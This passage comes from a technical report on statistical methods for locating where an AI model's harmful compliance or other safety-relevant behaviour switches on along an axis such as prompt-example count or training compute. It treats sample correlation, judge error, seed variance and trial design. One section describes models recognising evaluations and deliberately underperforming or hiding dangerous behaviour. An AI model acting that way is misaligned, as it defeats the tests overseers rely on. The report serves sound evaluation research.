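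Stopping every attempt at $10 solves this, because σ = 5 is always large enough for a score between 0 and 10. The algorithm then compares average costs under that cap, which is a slightly different quantity from average costs without it.

### Several samples from one prompt

Independence is the weaker part of the assumption, because a model refuses some prompts nearly every time and complies with others. In Larsen's refusal tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the time, and 68% of prompts got the same verdict under all 20 combinations of temperature and seed. If every answer were an independent draw from the same mix of verdicts, about 2.5% of prompts would have the same verdict all 20 times.

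Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If an evaluator takes m samples from each prompt, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent samples by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With 50 prompts, 20 samples from each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 samples are worth only about 150 independent ones. Even unlimited sampling from those 50 prompts would never be worth more than 50/0.3, or about 167.

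Real correlations can be about this large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Tests of emergent misalignment often use only eight questions. With 50 answers to each and ρ = 0.3, the 400 answers would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones, and the standard error of a rate could reach ten percentage points.

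This can break the guarantee, depending on how the evaluator assigns prompts to arms. Suppose the compliance rate is 50% at all 129 arms, but each arm has its own set of 50 prompts. Some sets will be easier by chance. With ρ = 0.3, the largest difference between neighbouring arms is typically about 15 percentage points. CPI would concentrate its sampling on that gap and certify it after about 26,000 samples, even though the behaviour never changes. Adaptive sampling makes the problem worse because it keeps repeating the same prompts beside the suspected jump, and the stopping rule counts every answer as new evidence.

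The best fix is to draw a new prompt for each sample. With one sample per prompt, the design effect is 1 and the guarantee covers the whole population of prompts. However, results from prompts that share a template can still be correlated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4.

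If prompts are scarce, the evaluator can draw a prompt at random from the same list for every sample, regardless of the arm. The samples are then independent and the guarantee holds, but only for the average over that list. To generalise to other prompts, the evaluator has to treat each prompt as one unit. For example, the library *evalci* (2026) calculates error bars by resampling whole groups of related answers. This method works poorly with few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% have an actual error rate of 8% to 12%.

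Repeating prompts can help when the evaluator only wants to compare two arms, because differences in difficulty largely cancel if both arms use the same prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to eight points, and averaging many answers per problem as well lowers it to between two and four. In the example with ρ = 0.3, the 1,000 samples would give as precise a comparison as about 1,430 independent ones if each prompt's difficulty affected both arms equally. CPI's formula doesn't use this gain, but an evaluator could use it in a final test of the two arms.

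Repeated prompts are most misleading when the behaviour is rare. The search for a 2% compliance rate in the previous section relied on 245 refusals in a row, which would happen 0.7% of the time at that rate. Suppose instead that the model always complies with 2% of prompts and never complies with the rest. If the 245 answers come from 49 prompts with five answers each, the chance that all of them are refusals is 37%.

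Published results don't always give enough detail to correct for noise. Kaur examined the model card for Anthropic's older Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but reported the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer.

### Judges that make mistakes

Evaluators usually have another language model score the answers, because reading thousands of them by hand takes too long. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly compliant answers that it labels as compliant. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of refusals that it labels as refusals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that if the true rate is θ, the judge will on average report

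p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

If both q₀ and q₁ are 0.9, every jump shrinks by a factor of 0.8, so a jump from 2% to 85% appears as one from 11.6% to 78%. The guarantee still holds because the jump stays in the same place and flat stretches stay flat. But the search needs about 1.6 times as many samples, since the number required grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the jump.

Real judges can be better or worse than this. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusals in models that accept audio, compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. These errors would multiply the number of samples needed by 1.4. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 small models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Their judge's labels gave an average non-refusal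 rate of 53%, which an audit reduced to 28%.

To correct such rates, Lee and colleagues estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled, then solve the formula for θ. In simulations with q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9, 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except at a few values of θ. The correction gives the right jump size, but it enlarges the noise along with the jump, so it doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to detect the jump.

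False alarms cause more trouble when the behaviour is rare. With q₀ = 0.9, even an arm where the model never complies appears to have a 10% rate, so a search with a tolerance of 1% would reject every arm. The evaluator would have to raise the cut-off to 10.8% and know q₀ very precisely. The minimum number of answers needed to certify a jump from 0% to 2% also rises from about 217 to about 4,800, far more than a 1.6-fold increase.

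Having a person check each answer that the judge flags removes the need for most of these extra answers. The search for a 2% rate took about 740 answers. Such a judge would wrongly flag about one in ten of them, so a person would have to read fewer than 100. The search would still need about 10% more answers to make up for the compliant ones that the judge misses.

Asking the same judge several times is less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of one item, so ten ratings gave about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Judges do vary a little. Larsen's judge gave different verdicts on 3.6% of pairs of identical answers from Qwen 2.5. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that when a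 judge's verdicts vary randomly, the estimated rate describes the model and judge together.

### Judge errors that change along the axis

Lee and colleagues' correction requires the judge to have the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the test answers. This may not hold if the variable being tested changes how the answers read. Suppose a model complies with 10% of requests at every steering strength, and the judge's sensitivity is always 0.9. If strong steering makes the text odd enough to lower the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.75, the reported compliance rate rises from 13.5% to 31.5%. CPI could certify this 18-point jump even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed, because its guarantee covers only the judge's verdicts. Further samples would strengthen the false conclusion that compliance had risen.

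*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that judge accuracy varies in this way. It compared judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. Accuracy depended on the attack, the model and the topic, and on average was only slightly better than chance. This probably understates how well judges do in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the clear refusals that are easiest to score were mostly missing.

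The evaluator can guard against a false jump by having people label fresh answers from both sides of the reported location, without telling them which side each answer came from. Graf and Thuot's verification test needs about 164 answers for a jump of 60 points, few enough to label by hand. For a smaller jump, the evaluator could estimate the judge's error rates separately on each side and use them to correct the measured rates of dangerous behaviour before comparing the two sides.

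### Cut-offs on a judge's score

Some evaluators apply a cut-off to a judge's score, such as Rao and colleagues' alignment cut-off of 30 out of 100. Like the benchmark pass marks discussed earlier, this can turn a steady decline into a step. Suppose the average score falls by eight points from each arm to the next, and individual scores have a standard deviation of five points. The table shows the share of answers that would count as misaligned with a cut-off of 70 or 30.

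| Average score at the arm | 82 | 74 | 66 | 58 | 50 | 42 | 34 | 26 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share below 70 | 1% | 21% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share below 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 21% | 79% | 99% |

Each cut-off produces a difference of 58 percentage points between two neighbouring arms, although the average score changes by the same amount from each arm to the next. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 30 moves this apparent jump five arms along the axis. The jump would be smaller if individual scores varied more. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the largest difference between neighbouring arms would be 13 percentage points.

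The error guarantee holds for the share of answers below the chosen cut-off, so the evaluator needs a reason for choosing that cut-off. An evaluator without one can run the search on the scores themselves, divided by 100, which avoids the artificial step that a cut-off introduces. Repeating the analysis with other cut-offs also shows whether the change point's location depends on the cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied its cut-off from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks. This supports before-and-after comparisons, but the exact location of a change point may be more sensitive to the cut-off.

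Three-way verdicts raise the same problem. Larsen's judge labelled 5.9% of Llama's answers as compliance and another 10.9% as partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as harmful raises the harmful rate to 16.8%, which could move a crossing point a long way.

### Differences between training runs

An evaluator who wants to know what share of harmful data makes models misbehave is asking about a training recipe, of which each model is only one example. Let τ be the standard deviation of the rate between models trained by the same recipe. With n independent outputs from one model, the variance of the estimate for the recipe is

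τ² + σ²/n.

Taking more outputs reduces only the second term. Using more prompts doesn't reduce the first term either because, as Wang points out, a training seed can affect the answers to many questions together.

Chang and colleagues measured τ using 25 recipes for pretraining data. Each recipe had three pretraining runs, and each run went through two versions of safety training that differed only in the order of the examples. A single model estimated its recipe's average non-refusal rate with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Even unlimited outputs from one model therefore estimate the recipe's rate only about as precisely as 210 independent samples would. Using three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 2.0 points.

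Results can also vary widely after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) trained five models with different seeds in each setting. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Some of this gap is probably sampling noise, since each figure comes from one answer to each of 440 prompts. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that three versions of a small Turkish model, trained on identical data with different seeds, failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials on one test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found that changing the seed made more difference than any tested change to the data or recipe.

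Suppose the true curve is flat, and the evaluator trains one model at each of nine shares of harmful data. With τ = 3.4 points, the largest difference between models at neighbouring shares will exceed eight points about half the time. Given enough outputs, CPI can certify this difference. The result would be correct for those models, but CPI would not guarantee that the recipe's behaviour changes at that share.

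The repair is to train several models at each share and treat each one as a single unit, just as with prompts. If training a model costs C and scoring an output costs c, the best number of outputs per model is

√(Cσ²/(cτ²)).

If a fine-tune costs $20, each output costs one cent, σ = 1/2 and τ = 3.4 points, then training another model becomes a better use of money after about 650 outputs from the current one. The same calculation applies to the arms beside a suspected jump, where an adaptive algorithm would otherwise keep querying the same two models.

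Variation between training runs doesn't affect the guarantee if the evaluator only wants to know about one released model. On axes such as the number of prompt examples, every arm uses the same model, so this variation can't create a false jump. But the location of a real jump may not carry over to the next model. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in 67% of model pairs after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Their largest models had a billion parameters, so the figures may differ for frontier models.

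Pretraining runs with the same random seed can still produce noticeably different models, because of small differences in how the chips carry out calculations. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and starting weights. The success rates of individual prompts on the original and repeated models had a correlation of 0.84, little more than the 0.81 for runs with different seeds. For models built on the same pretraining run, the correlation was 0.985.

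### Hosted models that change during a test

*A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. An update during an adaptive search can produce an answer that is wrong for both versions of the model. Suppose a model refuses with up to 40 examples and complies with 41 or more, and a halving search has narrowed the range to 32–48. The provider then updates the model so that it complies only with 61 or more. The search tests 40, 44, 46 and 47 examples, gets a refusal each time, and reports a jump between 47 and 48.

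A model update during the search breaks the error guarantee, which assumes fixed rates. The best protection is to use a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to change. Otherwise, the evaluator can retest both sides of the reported jump at the end, alternating between them. In the example, the updated model would refuse at both 47 and 48 examples, showing that the reported jump was a mistake. Retesting one reference arm throughout the search could reveal the change sooner.

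A model's wording can change even when the model has not been updated. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5, even at temperature 0, gave exactly the same text in all five attempts for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of tiny numerical differences when the software processes many requests together. An evaluator checking for an update should therefore compare compliance rates rather than wording.

During the tests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, companies often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful requests. If suspensions are more common at some arms than others, the missing answers could bias the comparison. Researchers can avoid suspensions by agreeing access with the provider beforehand or by using an open model.

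### Models that recognise a test

Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. The samples then measure how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and the guarantee applies only to that behaviour, which may differ from how the model behaves with users. The model may also be more likely to suspect a test at some points on the axis than at others. For instance, a prompt with 100 invented conversations may look more like a test than a prompt with five. A drop in compliance could then mark the point where the model becomes suspicious, even if its willingness to help a real user hasn't changed.

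More samples don't help, because the model's answers may all depend on the same judgement that it is being tested. Kaur argues that all such answers together can't provide more information about the model's safety than this judgement does.

Running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous capability partly checks whether the test can detect it. In Kaur's example, an attempt to draw out harmful behaviour succeeds 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is safe, so a failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If a dangerous model recognises the test and hides its behaviour, and only 30% of attempts succeed, a failure is only about 1.3 times as likely with a safe model. Testing the known dangerous model may not reveal this weakness, because that model may be worse at recognising tests than the one under evaluation.

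A model is less likely to recognise a test that resembles real use, for example one that takes prompts from consenting users' conversations and gives the model ordinary tools. If the point where dangerous behaviour switches on moves when only the realism of the setting changes, this is evidence that its original location depended on the test. An unchanged switch point does not rule out recognition, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

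## Trials of adaptive sampling in model evaluations

Several research groups have evaluated real language models by using earlier results to choose what to test next or when to stop. Their savings range from nothing to 97% of the planned tests. Most wanted an average score or a ranking, which is a different task from finding the point on an axis where a behaviour switches on. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on more efficient benchmark testing and divided the adaptive methods into those for choosing the next test item and those for deciding when to stop; Track-and-Stop does both.

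### Stopping when an average is precise enough

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an open-source tool for ending tests early, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The tool estimates a model's average score on a group of test items. After each batch of answers, it calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the average with a stated probability, by default 97%. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was five percentage points in Pilditch's trial. As a fallback, testing also stops when the interval is barely shrinking, even if it is still too wide.

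The trial covered nine settings, combining three types of score (pass or fail, a graded rubric and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten answers per item. Pilditch ran every test in full and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Optstop would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned answers overall, and 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores. Stopping early would have changed the average score by a mean of 0.6 percentage points and a maximum of 2.2.

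The tests that produced these savings did not always reach the target precision. If a model passes half the time, a 97% interval five points wide requires about 1,880 independent answers. In the trial's middling pass-or-fail setting, GPT-4o passed about half of its questions, and optstop would have stopped after at most about 820 answers, so the fallback rule probably ended that test. In separate simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, so an evaluator can't use optstop's interval in place of a guaranteed error probability δ.

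The percentage saved also depends on how many answers were originally planned, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that smaller plans leave less to save. A test that needs 142 answers saves 93% if 2,000 were planned, but only 29% if 200 were planned.

An evaluator could run optstop along an axis by treating each arm as a separate group of items. This would reduce the answers needed at each arm, but the evaluator would still have to test every arm. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, because a single success may reveal a dangerous capability. In a simple calculation that starts with all rates equally likely, reaching a five-point interval for a model that always refuses takes 68 answers without this adjustment and 348 with it. A search for a switch would then use most of its answers where the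 model always refuses. The lowest rate in Pilditch's nine settings was about 5%, so the main trial did not test this safeguard, although Pilditch checked it separately.

To measure rare behaviour, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) starts with 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% whose answers score closest to the behaviour, and generates variations on them. It repeats this until it reaches the behaviour. Each completed round corresponds to a tenfold drop in probability and takes 900 new answers. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 would take about 3,700 answers to reach, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would have a 69% chance of containing no example. The method needs a graded score, because if every refusal scores zero, it can't tell which prompts came closer to the behaviour. With such a score, an evaluator could use the method to check whether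 one or two arms meet a very low tolerance level.

### Concentrating on uncertain prompts

Kher and colleagues treated each prompt in a benchmark as an arm. They wanted to know how many prompts have a pass rate above a chosen threshold, where passing means, for example, refusing a harmful request. For each prompt, they calculated the probability γ that its pass rate is at or below the threshold. Their measure of uncertainty about the total is

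Σ γ(1 − γ),

summed over all the prompts. A prompt that almost certainly lies on one side of the threshold adds almost nothing, while one that could equally well lie on either side adds 1/4. The method asks the model whichever prompt should reduce this sum most, then updates the probabilities and repeats.

One study compared adaptive sampling with asking every prompt equally often. To compare two small OpenAI models on 80 MT-Bench prompts, the adaptive method needed less than half as many answers. On two sets of agent tasks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer. On JailbreakBench, with 100 harmful requests and a threshold of 0.95, it had no significant advantage.

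Kher and colleagues attribute that result to the threshold. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, but confirming this takes many answers. With the prior used for this benchmark, a prompt needs about 38 refusals in a row before there is a 95% chance that its refusal rate exceeds 0.95. Most prompts therefore remained uncertain for a long time, and the adaptive method kept sampling this large group, which sampling evenly would have covered anyway. At a threshold of 0.8, about nine refusals are enough, so the method can classify the easy prompts quickly and concentrate on the few with lower refusal rates. At thresholds of 0.8 or below, it saved 54% to 84% on the same benchmark.

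The same difficulty arises when an evaluator has to certify every arm separately against a low tolerance. A search along an axis can avoid it by assuming that the rate crosses the tolerance only once, so that a result at 64 examples is also evidence about the rates at 32 and 96. This assumption can't be applied to the prompts in a benchmark, because they have no such order.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that, with m unrelated test conditions, estimating every rate to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² answers, even if the evaluator chooses the conditions adaptively. In their proof, each condition has a rate slightly above or below one-half, chosen independently of the others. At least one condition must receive no more than 1/m of the answers, and results from the others give no information about it. Finding only the worst condition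 is no easier in general. For 129 conditions and a precision of five percentage points, m/ε² is about 52,000. Using far fewer answers along an axis therefore depends on assumptions about the response curve.

Kher and colleagues also found that a greedy version of their method, which does no deliberate exploration, was slightly more efficient than one that explores at random. This gives some support for dropping CPI's forced exploration, but the two problems differ. A greedy search for a jump can get stuck sampling near a false one, whereas their method returns to neglected prompts because of how it measures uncertainty.

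Their method for comparing two systems would be useful at the end of a search, when an evaluator could treat the arms on either side of a suspected jump as the two systems. It gives both systems the same prompts the same number of times, and favours the prompts that most reduce uncertainty about the difference between them. In a simulation with very few answers, it identified the better system in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for even sampling.

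### Questions near even odds

In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the evaluator looks for questions that a model passes about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, applied it to four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with a user. They used the Rasch formula from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty β:

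Pr(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 90% chance if its ability is 2.2 logits (units of log odds) higher. One answer provides p(1 − p) of information about ability, where p is the chance of passing, and this is greatest at p = 0.5. An answer at p = 0.5 provides about as much information as three answers to items that the model passes 90% of the time, or 25 answers to items that it passes 99% of the time.

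Here the axis is item difficulty, which the evaluator can't set directly. Wang and colleagues created items by combining plain requests with features that make them harder, such as a role-play story around a harmful request. They then estimated each item's difficulty from the answers of nine reference models, which each tried every item 40 times. For harmful requests they kept 293 items, which corresponds to about 105,000 answers before any new model is tested. The number of examples in a prompt needs no such calibration, because its values are already in order.

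To test a new model, the method chooses the calibrated item that is most informative given the current estimate of ability. If the model turns out to be stronger or weaker than all the reference models, the method composes new items and scores each one by

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

where p̂ is the observed pass rate. The score is 1 at even odds and 0 when the model always passes or always fails. The method then places the new items on the scale by testing them on the reference models.

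Accuracy was tested on five held-out models. When a model's ability was within the range of the reference models, the adaptive estimate differed from the estimate based on all the items by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the behaviour. When the pass rate is near 50%, a difference of 0.24 logits changes it by about six percentage points. Errors were mostly larger outside the reference range. On harmful requests, the adaptive estimate for Falcon-H1R-7B was 4.91, compared with 3.60 from all the original items. Adding new items lowered the adaptive estimate to 3.12, close to the 3.28 that Wang and colleagues obtained from all the original and new items together.

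The location at even odds is the crossing point for a tolerance of 50%. An evaluator with a tolerance of 5% would have to extrapolate from it, and the Rasch formula makes every item's curve equally steep. For a tolerance this low, choosing items that the model fails about 5% of the time is safer, although each answer then provides less information.

### Choosing models along the compute axis

The published result closest to this report's question comes from Zhang and colleagues, who fitted sigmoid curves to benchmark scores as a function of training compute and asked which models an evaluator should test to recover such a curve cheaply. They assumed that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, so testing one 70-billion-parameter model costs as much as testing ten 7-billion-parameter models.

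Their design begins with a rough guess at the curve. For each available model, it calculates how strongly the curve at that amount of compute depends on the four fitted numbers. If j(z) is the list of these sensitivities at log compute z, the information from a set of models is

M = Σ j(zᵢ) j(zᵢ)ᵀ,

and the variance of the fitted curve at any point z is roughly proportional to

j(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ j(z).

Models far below the climb help determine the curve's floor, models far above it help determine the ceiling, and models on the climb determine its position and steepness. The design selects models to keep the average variance low across the whole range, with priority for those that provide the most information for their cost. An extra term in the formula favours including models from every part of the compute axis.

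Zhang and colleagues checked the resulting curves on models from the following period. About 20% of the full testing budget gave nearly the same curves as testing every model, and 5% was enough for two of the six benchmarks, GPQA and MUSR. These are fivefold and twentyfold reductions, compared with 1.7-fold for CPI in the worked example with 100 arms.

Although they call the procedure adaptive sampling, it chooses models based on size, compute and the initial guess, without waiting for each new score. In Ling and colleagues' terms, it selects a fixed subset. The savings therefore come from assuming a sigmoid and accounting for costs. An evaluator could make the procedure adaptive by refitting the curve after each batch of models and using the new fit to choose the next batch.

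A fitted sigmoid also gives a crossing point. For a tolerance τ between the floor and the ceiling, it lies at

z\* = (log((τ − y₀)/(y₀ + L − τ)) − a)/β,

where y₀ is the floor, L the height of the climb, and a and β set its position and steepness. Zhang and colleagues measured errors in the height of the curve, and a small error there can move the crossing point a long way where the curve is nearly flat. If the rate rises by one percentage point for each doubling of compute, an error of two points moves the crossing by a factor of four in compute.

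A real jump would be a harder test of the design. If the initial guess puts a steep climb in the wrong place, the formula assigns little value to models near the true climb. The term that spreads models along the axis guards against this, much as forced exploration does in Track-and-Stop.

### Waiting time and poor comparability

Ling and colleagues report several drawbacks of adaptive testing. One is waiting time, because the evaluator can't send all the questions at once. If an answer takes ten seconds, the roughly 10,300 answers that CPI needed in the 100-arm example would take 29 hours one at a time. Sending them in batches of 100 would cut this to about 17 minutes and preserve the protection against false reports.

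Adaptive sampling also gives models different test paths, which makes their results harder to compare and reproduce. This matters less for locating a switch point than for estimating an average score, because two switch points are still positions on the same axis. However, if one search sampled mostly near 40 examples and the other near 90, the evaluator couldn't compare the two models' compliance rates at 60. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs of each test path.

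The chosen items may also be unrepresentative of the benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compared ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer. A method inspired by item-response theory estimated the full scores with an average error of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for random selection. Another method had an error of 4.4 points, so careful selection can help, but evaluators should always compare it with random sampling.

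Adaptive sampling also saves less when the models being compared are similar. Ling and colleagues note that telling two such models apart may take almost the full benchmark.

### Other searches for a boundary

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, looked for the model size at which answers to each question switched from wrong to right. They tested Qwen3 models of eight sizes, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, and kept the questions that every model up to a certain size got wrong and every larger model got right. They then used a balanced set of these questions to estimate where other models would fall in the Qwen3 range.

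Hu and colleagues found the switches by testing every model size. Repeatedly halving the range of sizes would need only three or four models per question, but it would miss questions on which a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds. They excluded such questions because this pattern may indicate that a model has memorised answers. They also recorded one outcome per question and model, so some switches could be due to chance. If all eight models guessed with even odds, about 2.7% of questions would still appear to switch once from failure to success.

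Time horizons are a better-known example of a point on an axis. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task and METR averages the times of the successful ones. An adaptive search could reduce the number of model attempts, but people would still have to time every new task.

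Some other methods solve only part of the problem. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* uses a bandit method that, unlike CPI, accounts for the price of each query, but it aims to pick the best model, prompt or setting. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) uses a change-point detector to decide when a system that repeatedly revises itself should stop. The detector processes the rounds in order and cannot resample an earlier one.

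Outside language models, *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) searches for jumps in the output of computer simulations. Its method trains a classifier to separate the two sides of a jump and chooses new test points to refine the estimated boundary. The paper shows that methods that fit a smooth function can fail when the output jumps, which could also be a problem for evaluators who rely on sigmoids.

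As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used Track-and-Stop, LCP or any other change-point bandit to locate a transition in a language model. The number of tests these algorithms would save on real response curves is therefore unknown.

### A trial that would answer the question

A fair trial would run all the methods on the same models and the same axis, and compare how many answers each needs to reach the same error rate. The number of examples in the prompt is a good first axis, because changing it requires no training. An open model would be best, since no provider can update it during the trial.

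The researchers would first make a dense reference scan, collecting 2,500 answers at each of 129 arms. If each answer came from a newly drawn prompt, every compliance rate would have a standard error of at most one percentage point. The 322,500 answers would cost roughly $37,000 at the uncached prices quoted for the many-shot sweep, and much less with caching or an open model. *Emergent Misalignment* used a similarly thorough scan, measuring behaviour at every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run.

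They could then replay each search on the stored answers. Whenever a method samples an arm, a program draws one of that arm's 2,500 answers at random, with replacement. The recorded rates are exactly the true rates for the replay, so errors in the reference scan can't make a correct search look wrong. A thousand replays would measure an error rate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, without new queries to the model.

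The trial should compare at least these methods:

- **Uniform grid.** Take the same number of answers at every arm, then find the best-fitting jump or the crossing point. The analysis should use the same assumptions about the curve as the adaptive methods do.
- **Halving.** Repeat each midpoint enough times to decide which half to keep.
- **Fitted sigmoid.** Refit the curve after each batch and test where another answer should be most informative. *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (2025) supplies a theoretical justification for a strategy of this kind, which test designers had long used as a rule of thumb.
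- **Track-and-Stop.** Run CPI as published and again without forced exploration. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) calls forced exploration one of the main causes of Track-and-Stop's poor performance in practice. It describes a replacement that gives rarely sampled arms a bonus, which shrinks as evidence about them accumulates.

The comparison should also include LCP. Graf and Thuot suggest that a single stage of LCP could work with a fixed budget, which would also let it stop when the evaluator has asked for more jumps than exist.

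The researchers should adjust each method's threshold or budget until the method is wrong in 5% of replays, then compare the average number of answers each one needs. If they used the published stopping rules, the differences would mainly reflect how conservative the proofs are. They should tune the methods on some curves and report results on others, because a method tuned to one curve could succeed there by starting near the known switch.

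Trials also need a definition of a wrong answer before they begin. On a gradual curve, every gap between neighbouring settings is technically a change point, so the main task should be to find where the rate of dangerous behaviour crosses a stated tolerance, to within a stated margin. Finding the largest jump can be a separate task, limited to curves where the reference scan shows a clear jump.

The trial needs several models and behaviours, because replaying one curve a thousand times gives no information about other curves. It should include curves that rise gradually, curves with a narrow band of compliance, and flat curves, on which any reported switch is a false alarm. Twenty curves at full density would take about 6.5 million answers. Collecting 400 answers per arm would reduce the total to about a million, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points for each rate.

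The researchers should also record token use, the number of fine-tunes on a training axis, and the number of successive rounds, which determines the waiting time. A method that needs the fewest answers could still be a poor choice if it requires 50 fine-tunes, one after another.

METR's data would allow a smaller trial without any new model runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses two public releases, one with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs and one with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. Researchers could hide the results and let each method reveal one run at a time as it searches for a model's time horizon. Because the releases overlap and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the trial would test how well each method finds a crossing point from correlated scores, rather than how well it finds a clean jump.

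The best methods from the replays would then need a live run on a model that nobody had scanned, followed by a dense scan to check the answer. Replays use stored answers, so they cannot reproduce a provider's update, a suspended account or a delay between batches. A live run would also show how many answers an evaluator uses to choose the range, check the judge and repair failed queries, which the formulas all leave out.
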